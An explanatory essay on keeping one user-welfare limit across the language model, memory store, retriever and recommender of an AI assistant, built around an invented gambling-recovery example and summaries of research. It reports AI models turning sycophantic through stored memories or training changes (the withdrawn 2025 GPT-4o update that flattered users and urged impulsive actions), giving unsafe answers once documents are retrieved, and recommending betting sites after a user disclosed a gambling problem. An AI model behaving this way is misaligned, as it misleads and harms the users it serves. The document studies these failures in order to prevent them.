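# Applying one user-welfare constraint across assistant, memory, retrieval and recommender components

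## Personal assistants built from several components, and the constraint they share

A personal AI assistant is software that answers a person's questions and does small jobs for them in ordinary language. The user sees one chat window, but many products run several programs behind it: a large language model that writes the replies, a memory store that keeps facts about the user between conversations, a retriever that fetches documents, and a recommender that picks products, posts or advertisements to show alongside the replies. Different teams build and update these programs, sometimes at different companies, and each team mostly tests its own.

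Each component can pass its own tests while the whole product still harms the person using it. To prevent that, someone has to set a single limit on harm to the user and apply it to the components' combined behavior. This is difficult because no single team builds the whole product.

### What each component does

The language model is a neural network that generates text one fragment at a time from a prompt. Developers first train it to predict text, then adjust it toward replies that human or automated raters score well, so it roughly optimises for a good answer in the current conversation. It carries nothing over between conversations, so any information it uses about a particular user must be in the prompt.

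The memory store supplies that information. *Thinking Ahead* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads past conversations and extracts short factual statements about preferences, plans and past events. The system adds new facts, overwrites old ones that have changed, and, once 50 new facts have accumulated, merges those that are close in both meaning and time. When the user asks something, the store compares the question with the facts using embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning near each other) and returns the nearest matches. The system keeps the full conversation logs but does not search them at that point, so the model does not receive details that were never stored as facts.

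How much information is lost depends on how the system summarises it. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Fitbit health assistant, which reduces "Wow, bananas are awesome!" to "Likes bananas". Newer entries replace older ones that conflict with them, and the system filters the rest by relevance and age. The designers of such a store want a small, consistent set of facts that later conversations can use, which is a different aim from keeping whatever matters most to the user's safety. *The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025) gives the example of a party-planning assistant whose summary omits a guest's gluten restriction. Every later step then runs correctly but relies on the faulty summary.

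A retriever searches a body of documents to ground an answer in outside text. *MemX* (2026) distinguishes this from searching the personal memories that build up through daily use. The retriever takes a query, finds the passages that match it best and adds them to the model's prompt. Its designers judge it by how relevant those passages are to the query. The two kinds of search can interact. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant may use remembered details such as location or diet to refine a web search for a restaurant.

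The recommender uses a user's history to estimate how well each candidate item suits them, then ranks the items. Commercial recommenders usually aim for a measurable response, such as a click or a purchase. ChatGPT's advertising system, for example, selects ads by expected relevance and outcomes, and also weighs advertisers' bids when several ads are eligible, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. It runs on separate systems from the chat model. With personalisation on, it can use the current conversation (including replies), past chats and memories, but the chat model receives no information about which ad the user saw unless the user asks about an ad.

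### How replies become memories

Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo give formal definitions of memory retrieval and memory update. A simplified version of their notation, with a document retriever and a recommender added, describes one turn *t* of a conversation:

```
m(t)   = Q( M(t), i(t) )                  memories relevant to the user's message i
d(t)   = D( i(t), m(t) )                  documents the retriever finds
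o(t)   = f( i(t), m(t), d(t) )            the model's reply
a(t)   = rank( i(t), o(t), M(t), H(t) )   the item shown, given click history H
M(t+1) = M(t) + R( i(t), o(t) )           the new memory store
```

R distils the raw conversation into facts, and "+" is whatever rule merges them with the old ones. The last line matters most because it includes the reply o(t). In Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo's definition, R distils the assistant's reply as well as the user's words, and an extraction prompt printed in *Self-Evolving LLM Memory Extraction Across Heterogeneous Tasks* (2026) also covers the assistant's responses. So a reply can enter the store, come back in a later prompt and influence the next reply. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) makes the general point that one interaction can influence behaviour long after its original context has disappeared. Extraction can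 also distort what it passes on. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that this step substantially increases sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief.

The recommender has its own feedback loop through H, since the user's clicks affect later rankings. In ChatGPT the two loops are partly separate. OpenAI states that clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to memory, though a conversation in which the user asks about an ad can inform later chats.

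### Terms

A *component* is a part of the system that is built or updated separately. Where one component ends is partly a choice. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that an outside auditor sees a content-moderation service as one component, while someone with internal access sees a model, filters, review queues and customisation layers. In practice, it is useful to treat whatever one team can change without asking the others as one component, since Neumann and Singh also observe that each party typically sees and controls only the parts it manages. The *pipeline* is the components together with the data that passes between them, including any loops.

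*Local compliance* means that a component follows its own rules and passes its own tests when judged on its own. Software engineers treat this as a starting point. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) quotes a standard description of integration testing, which looks for problems between components on the assumption that they "have all passed their local tests".

A *user-welfare constraint* is a limit on harm to the individual user that the whole pipeline must respect, whatever else it optimises. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) defines user welfare safety as the degree to which a model's advice is safe for a particular person who acts on it, given that person's circumstances and vulnerabilities. In the study, an AI judge graded the same financial and health advice twice, once for a generic user and once with a user profile attached. The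 generic grade was 5 out of 7 ("safe"), but the grade for highly vulnerable users was 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). No human experts validated the judge, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but grades fell across three assistants and both subjects. A user-welfare constraint also considers the particular person, but it covers everything the pipeline puts on the screen, including advertisements, rather than advice alone.

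An *interaction failure* is a breach that occurs when components act together but not when each is changed or tested alone. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 43 such failures between pairs of updates to AI agents, where each update was harmless by itself.

### The rent-money example

In a hypothetical case, a user told their assistant some months ago that they were recovering from problem gambling. Today they ask how to raise rent money quickly.

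| Component | Its own rule | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store | Keep no health data | Drops the recovery, keeps "follows betting odds" |
| Retriever | Return relevant pages on lawful options | Returns a page on lawful high-cost loans |
| Language model | Be accurate and kind | Writes a sympathetic, correct reply using that page |
| Recommender | Promote legal products, ranked by likely clicks | Promotes a legal betting app |

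Each of the four components complies when judged on its own. The memory team can show that no health data remains in memory. The retrieved page is on topic, the reply contains no error, and the recommender's estimate is probably right, since a person who follows betting odds and needs cash may well tap on a betting app. Together, though, the components give the user a choice between expensive debt and the betting they are trying to give up. Feedback loops can then make matters worse. The extraction step may record an interest in short-term loans, and a tap on the app goes into the click history, so the next session starts from a more misleading picture of the user.

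The memory rule has close counterparts in real products. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks, according to *Your Year with ChatGPT*. The company had already announced that approach in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* states a similar aim of avoiding proactive assumptions about health. For a while, OpenAI had a stricter design, described in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, in which health memories never flowed back into other chats. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, health conversations can now create memories for use elsewhere, unless the user keeps them in a project with its own memory. There are good privacy reasons for the stricter design, but it also withholds from the other components the one fact that might have led them to protect the user.

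The advertising half of the example departs further from current practice, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) ban gambling ads, allow personal-loan ads only case by case from approved US advertisers, and keep ads out of conversations about serious financial hardship or housing instability, which would plausibly include a plea for rent money.

A rule against showing betting ads next to money troubles would fix the invented recommender's behavior in this session, but not necessarily in later ones. Suppose the same user asks for something to do on a Saturday afternoon, and the recommender offers the betting app again. Nothing in that conversation signals trouble. The fact that makes the suggestion harmful is in an old conversation, and the memory store discarded it to comply with its own rule. A blanket ban on gambling promotions would work, though it would cost the business money.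 But the same problem would come back with alcohol, crash diets or day trading, because no product can ban everything that is bad for someone.

Keeping the recovery in memory does not fully solve the problem either. A CNET journalist asked chatbots for betting advice, then asked a question that referred to a gambling problem, then asked for betting advice again. According to Tulane University's *CNET* (2025), a news item about the article, ChatGPT and Gemini both gave it without acknowledging the disclosure, even though it was a few lines up in the same chat. Peigné and Portocarrero (2026), in *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites*, report that across seven chatbots and ten European countries, three quarters of replies to their prompts recommended gambling sites without a European licence. Testing the chatbot on its own exposes the fault in both cases, so neither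 is an interaction failure, but they show that a component can receive a warning and still fail to act on it.

Passing more data between components can also do harm, by causing the system to overreact to a user rather than overlook them. Neumann and Singh describe a hypothetical workplace support chatbot whose user writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the user's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the combination as a mental health crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about a moment of stress.

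### The constraint for the example

The constraint for the invented product is this: fewer than 1 in 100 sessions of at-risk users may steer them toward gambling or high-cost credit. As a probability,

```
P( session steers toward gambling or high-cost credit | user is at risk ) < 0.01
```

The condition after the bar restricts the calculation to sessions from at-risk users, which can change whether the product meets the limit. Suppose the product handles 100,000 sessions a day, 2,000 of them from at-risk users, and 100 of those 2,000 steer the user toward a betting app or a costly loan. That is 1 in 1,000 of all sessions, well below the limit of 1 in 100. But it is 1 in 20 of the sessions from the people the constraint exists to protect, which is five times the limit.

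The constraint applies to the system as a whole, so the memory team can keep deleting health data and the recommender team can keep predicting clicks, provided that what reaches at-risk users stays under the limit. But the constraint conflicts with the privacy rule. Once the memory store has deleted the record of the user's recovery, the recommender has no information that would make it limit what it shows. The company also has no record that this session belongs among the 2,000, so it doesn't count the resulting breach.

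Keeping a pipeline within such a limit takes several steps, each building on the one before. The team first writes the constraint precisely enough that two people checking the same session would agree on whether it was breached. Then they map the pipeline and look for dangerous combinations, such as a deleted record of the user's recovery combined with a ranking driven by clicks. Next they divide the limit among the components. Each component gets a contract that states what it may assume about its surroundings and what it must guarantee, and the team calculates whether the guarantees together imply the limit. They then train the components that learn from data to stay within the limit. Since training will leave some failures, the team also enforces the constraint while the system runs, and tests the assembled product both before release and afterwards, as components change.

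## How acceptable components combine to harm a user

The rent-money example is invented, but researchers have tested several of the component pairings in it. The evidence is strongest for memory combined with a language model, mixed for retrieval, and sparse for recommenders. Safe components can provably form an unsafe whole, so all of these failures are possible in theory. Finding out how often they happen requires measuring the components separately and then together, and few experiments do both.

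### Memory and the language model

Suppose the user in the example once told their assistant about a football betting system that always made money, and the assistant explained why no such system works. The memory store recorded "User has a betting system that makes money". A month later the user asks how to raise money for rent, the store supplies that sentence, and the model bases its advice on it. This is memory-induced sycophancy, in which the model agrees with a user's belief because that belief was stored in memory.

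*Recalling Too Well* measured the effect with a benchmark called MIST. Researchers at the AI company Writer took 398 multiple-choice questions on science and medicine from existing collections, along with 200 that ask which of two actions is right in an everyday situation. For each question, a language model invented a misconception that would lead someone to a particular wrong answer. Two models then acted out a short conversation in which a user asserted the misconception and an assistant kindly corrected it. The model under test then received the original question.

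The experiment varied what came with that question. Sometimes the model saw nothing else, and sometimes it saw the whole earlier conversation. In the remaining conditions a commercial memory system (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had processed the conversation, and the model saw only the memories that the system returned. The main measure leaves out questions that the model could not answer anyway:

```
               right without any earlier conversation,
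               then switched to the user's wrong answer
sycophancy  =  ----------------------------------------
               right without any earlier conversation
```

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave these results, averaged over five runs:

| What the model sees | Sycophancy, science | Sycophancy, moral | Accuracy, moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% | 89.7% |
| Mem0 memories | 3.5% | 41.2% | 55.7% |
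| MemOS memories | 2.6% | 34.3% | 62.3% |
| Zep memories | 3.7% | 18.1% | 78.6% |

Each moral question has two options, so 55.7% is barely better than guessing. The four other models showed a similar pattern. On moral questions, sycophancy rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0 for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, and from 16.2% to 69.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Across five models, three memory systems and two subjects, memory lowered sycophancy in only one of the 30 comparisons (MiniMax 2.5 with MemOS, on science).

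The effect on science questions is small, and for MemOS it was not significant on one of the two tests. The effect on moral questions is large, but some of them are closer to manners than to wrongdoing. One asks whether to end a relationship by text message, where an assistant should arguably respect the user's view. The source collection excluded norms that its contributors found controversial, so the "right" answers have broad support. Still, a model's answer to such a question is probably less stable than its answer about a fact of chemistry, which would make it easier for a stored opinion to change it.

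### What extraction loses

In one MIST conversation, the user claimed that smoking habits hardly differ between vegetarians and meat-eaters, and the assistant replied that they often differ. Mem0 stored the claim without the reply. When GPT-5.2 was later asked about comparing the two groups' health, it switched from the right answer to the user's. The stored memory accurately recorded what the user believed, so it would pass a test of the memory store alone. GPT-5.2 mostly resists such claims when it can read the whole conversation.

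The researchers then separated the content of the memories from the way the prompt presented them. On moral questions, the sycophancy rate was 31.2% with extracted memories under the usual memory prompt, 21.4% with the full conversation under that same prompt, and 12.6% with the full conversation under a minimal prompt. Losing the correction explains much of the effect, but presenting text as "memories" also seems to make the model give it more weight.

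Shortening the conversation is not harmful in itself. When the researchers replaced the memories with summaries written by a language model, sycophancy fell by roughly half, and it did not rise consistently as the summaries got shorter. A summary usually records that the assistant disagreed, whereas a list of facts about the user has no obvious place for that.

Sycophancy fell sharply when users retracted their mistaken views. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate was nearly the same whether the assistant had agreed with the user's moral view (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). Zep, which keeps more of what the assistant says, did better when the assistant challenged the user. But when the user admitted the mistake, the rate dropped to 6.9% with Mem0 and 5.8% with MemOS, so these systems do record a correction if the user states it. In ordinary use, many people will stay unconvinced or close the window,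 and their misconception will remain in the memory store.

Accurate memories can also help. When the user had been right and the model wrong, memories from Mem0 and MemOS moved the model to the correct answer on about 87% of moral questions and a little under 40% of science questions. The moral figure is based on few cases, because GPT-5.2 gets only about ten of the 200 questions wrong unaided. Giving the model the full conversation worked nearly as well, at 72% and 40%. Compared with keeping the full conversation, the memory systems greatly increased sycophancy but improved correction only a little.

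The researchers tried three fixes, all on Mem0. The first added a warning to the prompt that memories may reflect opinions or misconceptions. The second relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would extract them too. The third dropped extraction and stored summaries of about the same length instead. The researchers separately tested recall over long dialogues to check whether memory was still useful after these changes.

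| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy, science | Sycophancy, moral | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning in the prompt | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's messages included | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summaries instead of extraction | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries do best, at 12.8%, but that is still about twice the rate with the full conversation. Neither of the stronger fixes is ready for a product. Relabelling the messages confuses who said what. In the text-message case, the store recorded that the user favoured breaking up by text and also believed that people should do it in person. The summaries have no mechanism for updating, so contradictory ones would pile up over months of use. The fixes do show that a store can stay useful with far less sycophancy, so the problem lies in the design and is not an unavoidable result of having a memory.

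### When the right memory still misleads

Better extraction would not prevent every failure, because a model can misuse a memory that the store extracted and retrieved correctly. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this separately from extraction by placing ready-made memories in the prompts of 18 models and asking questions that called for an objective answer. The median model failed on 97% of the cases designed to provoke sycophancy. On another set, which tested whether memories from one part of a person's life distorted answers about another, the median failure rate was 53%. In the worst pairing, memories about education affected answers about health 61% of the time.

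Those figures describe hard cases. A search procedure looked for combinations of memory and question that made models fail, and a case counted as a failure if even one of three replies went wrong. Ordinary conversations would go wrong much less often. The comparisons within the study are more informative. Removing the memories reduced sycophancy substantially, so the memories contributed to it. Being good at using memory gave little protection. Google's Gemini 3 Pro missed helpful memories in only 4% of cases, so a team that tested only recall would rate it near the top, but it failed on every sycophancy case.

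Filtering out memories before the model sees them can reduce sycophancy, but it can also remove helpful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues raised the similarity threshold for including a memory. At the strictest setting, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, which is close to having no memory. Using a language model as the filter preserved more of the helpful memories but left sycophancy almost unchanged. A false belief about betting is highly relevant to a question about betting, so a filter that selects for relevance will tend to let it through.

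*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tested whole memory systems, running seven of them with two models. On factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74% of the time without memory and between 56% and 63% with it. The results complicate the explanation that extraction causes the harm, because accuracy fell about as much, to 62%, when the model was given the full dialogue. In MIST, the full conversation had done almost no harm.

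The difference may come from what the conversations contained. In the main MIST tests, the full conversation included an assistant's correction of the user. Xiang and colleagues planted the misleading material as natural remarks about experience or preference, which an assistant would have less reason to correct. A MIST variant is consistent with this explanation. When the assistant agreed with the user instead of correcting them, sycophancy on moral questions with the full conversation rose to 15.5%. Keeping the correction therefore helps if there was one, but the model has to challenge the belief itself if nobody has done so.

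In MemSyco-Bench, too, three of the memory systems made most of their errors (61% to 62%) after retrieving the relevant memory, when run with the small model Qwen3-8B. Updated preferences caused particular trouble. With Mem0, the model was right 53% of the time when it received only the newer memory, and 26% of the time when it received the old one as well. The rent-money user has that kind of history. Even if the store kept the recovery from gambling, it might return that memory alongside "follows betting odds", and the model would have to work out which one still describes the user.

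Giving the model a general caution about memory improved its answers when a memory conflicted with evidence, by 31.6 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the full dialogue. But it made personalised answers 13 to 21 points worse. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average performance in every setting tested, apparently because it prompted the model to defend its first answer.

### Retrieved documents and the language model

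A retriever can change a model's behaviour even when every document is harmless. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds retrieved text to the prompt. For each question, a standard keyword-based retriever found the five best-matching paragraphs in English Wikipedia, and the prompt included an instruction to answer only from those paragraphs. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified each reply as safe or unsafe.

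Meta's Llama-3-8B gave unsafe replies to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. Bad documents were not the main reason. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained material that the judges labelled unsafe, and the overall rate breaks down as follows:

```
safe documents:     0.947 × 0.079  ≈  0.075
unsafe documents:   0.053 × 0.315  ≈  0.017
                                      -----
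all unsafe replies                ≈   0.092
```

Unsafe replies were about four times as likely with unsafe documents as with safe ones (31.5% against 7.9%), but unsafe documents were so rare that safe ones accounted for roughly 82% of the unsafe replies. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe replies rose from 3.6% without documents to 11.4% with safe ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hardly changed, going from 0.3% to 0.7%. Gemma-7B appeared to become safer, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions in a separate test, so it was probably just bad at using documents.

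An and colleagues read some of the replies and found two problems. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, as when it turned an article about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. At other times it ignored the instruction to rely on the documents and added dangerous knowledge of its own, which it would have withheld without the documents. They suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse questions asked on their own, and that it doesn't carry over to requests to summarise sources because these look too different. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

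The 7.9% may be inflated because An and colleagues marked a document as unsafe only if two automated judges agreed, so some documents with usable answers may have counted as safe. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) avoided much of this problem by choosing the documents in advance. It tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a set that contained the answer, a set on the same topic without the answer, and random articles on subjects such as gardens.

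All five models were least safe when the documents contained the answer. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, Qwen-2.5-7B produced clearly more harmful replies than it did without documents, and Phi-4 produced slightly more. Gemma, Ministral and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near or below their levels without documents. The Llama result is notable because the 0.3% and 7.9% figures came from an earlier version of that model.

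The models gave their safest replies when supplied with random documents, so extra text alone does not seem to make them less cautious. Some of this safety is weak, though, because the models often declined for lack of information in the documents, without identifying the request as dangerous. Asked how to cause fatal car accidents, Phi-4 refused without documents and suggested contacting local authorities if the user was worried. With random documents, it replied only that the articles were about gardening.

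The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the questions in RAG-Safety-Bench came from particular Wikipedia articles, and small models often cannot answer them without the article. Even if these models answered without documents and did not refuse, they would have little harmful knowledge for an on-topic page to bring out. Both studies support the view that a safety test without retrieval is not enough to establish how a model behaves with it. But harmless documents make models unsafe only for some combinations of model and document set, so a team would have to test its own. RAG-Safety-Bench reports only one run per condition, and the models in the earlier study date from 2024 or before.

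Neither study covers the rent-money case directly. Both use questions that the model ought to refuse, whereas a person asking how to pay the rent deserves an answer. RAG-Safety-Bench leaves out specialised advice, such as medical and legal questions, because it depends too much on context, which a user-welfare constraint has to take into account. The closest result is that Qwen and Ministral became more likely to give harmful replies about suicide when the documents contained the answer. For money advice, this suggests at most that a model might omit its usual warning about high-cost loans when it summarises a lender's page.

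### Chats that feed a recommender

A clean experiment on this pairing would keep the recommender fixed, turn its access to the chat on and off, and count the harmful items that at-risk users see in each case. The closest studies each lack part of this design, so the causal evidence is limited.

Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, studied TikTok, where users type into a search box instead of a chatbot. They created 30 new accounts and ran two searches from each on the first day. Half the accounts searched for expressions of distress, such as feeling lonely and empty, and half for help, such as mental health advice. For a week, a program then watched 40 recommended videos a day on each account, lingering on mental health videos, skipping them, or treating all videos alike.

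Watching behaviour affected the feed far more than the initial search did. Mental health videos filled about 45% of the feed for accounts that lingered on them and 11% to 20% for the others, whichever search they had started with. Searching for help brought more supportive videos to the accounts that lingered, but potentially harmful ones kept appearing, including some about suicide and self-harm. Jamie and colleagues conclude that the recommender treats distress and a request for help as roughly the same signal of interest in a topic.

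A recommender could make the same mistake with a chat about recovering from gambling, by treating it as a sign of interest in gambling. However, the study offers limited support for this analogy. It used five accounts per condition, and the program that sorted the videos was only moderately accurate at spotting harmful ones, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%. Every account also made a search, so the study did not measure how much mental health content would have appeared without one.

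Joining the two components into one does not remove the problem either. *SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a single language model holds the conversation and picks the films or games. In its example, a user wants a film about a heroine who fights monsters, suitable for an eight-year-old girl, and mentions a severe phobia of firearms. *Resident Evil* fits the plot request but conflicts with the phobia. The warning was already in the conversation, as it was when chatbots gave betting advice after a gambling disclosure, so the failure did not occur between components.

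Language models can also pass on guesses as facts. In examples from *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026), GPT-4o inferred new users' gender from their age and job title and suggested gendered products, such as a men's watch. When recommending autobiographies, it inferred political leanings from gender, age and location. *EchoTrace* (2026) hypothesizes that such guesses might grow when a model writes an overconfident profile, the user responds to the resulting recommendations, and those responses become training data for the next round. Neither this hypothesis nor the individual GPT-4o examples show how often these problems occur.

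Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts, videos and ads they see on its platforms. At the time, more than a billion people were using Meta AI each month. In the company's example, someone who chats about hiking may start to see hiking groups and ads for boots. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025), a record of Facebook's new privacy policy, lists the AI's responses among the data collected, along with the user's prompts and feedback. What the model writes can therefore reach other parts of the product as information about the user.

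Meta says it does not use conversations about topics such as health, religion, sexual orientation and political views to show ads. Problem gambling might fall under health, but debt and an interest in betting odds are not on the list. The promise also covers only ads, not recommended posts and videos. By the logic of the hiking example, a user who asks Meta AI about betting could see suggestions for betting groups, though nothing in the announcement shows that this has happened.

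The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has asked the US Federal Trade Commission to oversee and suspend the practice. EPIC argues that Meta launched generative AI features in September 2023 but did not disclose this use of chats until October 2025. The allegation is about privacy and disclosure, and EPIC offers no measurement of what users saw.

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 and had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ad system can draw on past chats and memories, but it keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health or politics. That rule controls where ads appear, and OpenAI does not say whether a sensitive memory can influence which ad appears beside a chat on an unrelated, harmless topic. If it can,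 the rule would not protect the invented user who asks for something to do on a Saturday afternoon. The chat model could not warn that user either, because it cannot see the ad by default.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed them. Those are reasonable signs that most users tolerate the ads, but these measures would not detect the harm at issue here, because someone who is tempted by an ad into a bad decision does not dismiss it.

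### Updates that looked good separately

The best-known case of combined changes going wrong in a real product happened inside one language model. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the causes.

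The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals that score the model's replies in training. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

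As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal has a weight of 1, three teams each add something with a weight of 0.3, and sycophancy stays under control as long as the main signal makes up at least 60% of the total. Any one addition leaves the main signal with 1/1.3, or 77%, of the total, so each team's test passes. All three together leave it with 1/1.9, or 53%, so the combined model fails.

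OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase. This is consistent with MIST, in which every conversation contained a misconception. Across all of ChatGPT's traffic, most stored memories are presumably harmless facts about diets and jobs, so an average would hide the effect on people whose memories are not harmless.

It is less clear that the episode counts as an interaction failure, which requires each change to be harmless alone. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not test for sycophancy, so "looked beneficial" means only that the changes did well on other measures. The thumbs-up signal might have caused trouble on its own. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with pairs of updates is firmer evidence on that point because it checked each update separately.

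The review process failed in a way that is relevant to any such product. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' response. People tend to like being agreed with, and the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings used in training, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had learned to please users.

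## Writing the welfare constraint so that it can be checked

Two reviewers could apply the rent-money constraint to the same session and disagree about whether it was a breach. If the assistant explains payday loans because the user asked about them, one reviewer may call that steering the user toward high-cost credit and the other may call it an answer. A checkable version has to settle more than the first one did:

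| Choice | First version | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Which users | "At-risk users" | Whether a disclosure from two years ago still counts |
| Which harm | Steering toward gambling or high-cost credit | Whether an answer can be steering, and what rate of interest is high |
| What period | One session | How many bad sessions one person may have |
| Who judges | Not stated | Whether the judge knows the user's history |
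| What threshold | 1 in 100 | Whether a mild breach counts as much as a severe one |
| What may override it | Not stated | Whether the user can switch the protection off |

### Average, chance and group limits

Let H be the harm that a user suffers over some period, such as money lost. A team can limit it in several ways:

```
average limit:   E[H] ≤ d
chance limit:    P( H ≥ h ) ≤ ε
group limit:     P( H ≥ h | group g ) ≤ ε_g     for every group g
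```

E[H] is the average of H over all users, and h is the smallest loss that counts as harm. The average doesn't show how losses are spread. It is £1 whether 1,000 users lose £1 each or one of them loses £1,000 and the others lose nothing. With h set at £500, the chance that a user is harmed is zero in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

An average can also let one user's gains cancel another's losses. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarises a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings produced substantial but unevenly distributed gains for consumers compared with showing everyone the bestsellers. A chance limit doesn't let gains offset losses, but it treats a loss of £500 and a loss of £50,000 alike. A team that wants to distinguish them can set two chance limits, with a much lower ε for the larger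 loss.

Neither kind of limit protects a small group. Suppose that 2% of users face a 20% chance of harm and everyone else faces a 0.1% chance:

```
0.02 × 0.20  +  0.98 × 0.001  =  0.00400 + 0.00098  ≈  0.005
```

The overall rate is about 0.5%, which passes a 1% limit, yet the 2% suffer four fifths of the harm. Their rate could rise to 45% before the overall rate reached 1%. Limiting the average of H instead of the chance of harm would not help here, because the two are equal when H only records whether harm occurred (1 or 0).

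A limit of 1% for each group would catch this. If every group meets the limit, the whole population does too, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates. Choosing the groups is difficult. Broad groups can hide badly served people, just as the whole population does, while very narrow ones are too small to measure, since one harmed person in a group of 20 users makes the rate 5%.

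### Who judges, and what the judge knows

The study by Kempermann and colleagues is the main evidence that a judge needs to know who the user is. Their definition of user welfare safety covers financial, psychological and physical harm from acting on advice. They contrast it with universal safety, which concerns dangers that do not depend on who is asking, such as help with a cyberattack.

The researchers collected 2,700 Reddit posts on health and money and used language models to turn the relevant ones into general questions. They kept 48 questions, six on each of eight themes, including debt, dieting and high-risk habits such as gambling. People with postgraduate degrees and professional experience in healthcare or finance then wrote profiles of fictional clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 facts, such as income, debts, health and family situation. GPT-5,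 Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing the profiles.

OpenAI's o3 model judged the answers. It scored the likelihood of harm, the severity of that harm and the adequacy of any safeguards, and combined these into an overall grade from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). These are the lowest and highest average grades among the three assistants:

| Subject | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
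|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.6–5.0 | 5.4–5.8 | 4.4–4.9 | 2.9–3.2 |
| Health | 5.0–5.1 | 5.1–5.4 | 4.0–4.5 | 2.8–3.0 |

The grade without a profile was slightly too harsh for people with plenty of resources and about two points too generous for the most vulnerable. In one case the invented client was a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia, and the question was how to lose weight without a gym. The assistant recommended eating a little less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist. It suggested only at the end that people with a history of disordered eating consult a professional.

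A second case is less convincing. A delivery driver who earns $18,000 a year and has credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues criticise the reply for advising the driver to put the money in a savings account, because the card charges far more interest than the account pays. But the next step in the reply is to pay off high-interest debt.

Users often give some background when they ask for advice, so the researchers also tested adding one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. Professionals ranked the facts by relevance to safe advice, and regular chatbot users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance. With five facts in the prompt, grades for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4. The two ways of judging still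 differed by 0.7 to 0.9 points in finance and 1.3 to 1.4 in health.

Prompts with five of the 14 facts still omit nine, which probably explains part of that gap. The judge's instructions may explain some of the rest. They allow the judge to grade one point lower for highly vulnerable users than the other scoring rules imply, so up to half of the original two-point fall could come from the rules. In finance, the gap that remained after fuller prompts is smaller than that one point, so the claim that fuller prompts cannot close it is weak there, though it is stronger for health. The study also seems to count differences in either direction as part of the gap. If so, ordinary inconsistency in the judge would keep the gap above zero.

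Validating the judge against experts would help, but experts may disagree. The ten professionals who ranked facts for debt management agreed closely (0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1). For substance use and high-risk habits, the theme that includes gambling, agreement was only 0.15.

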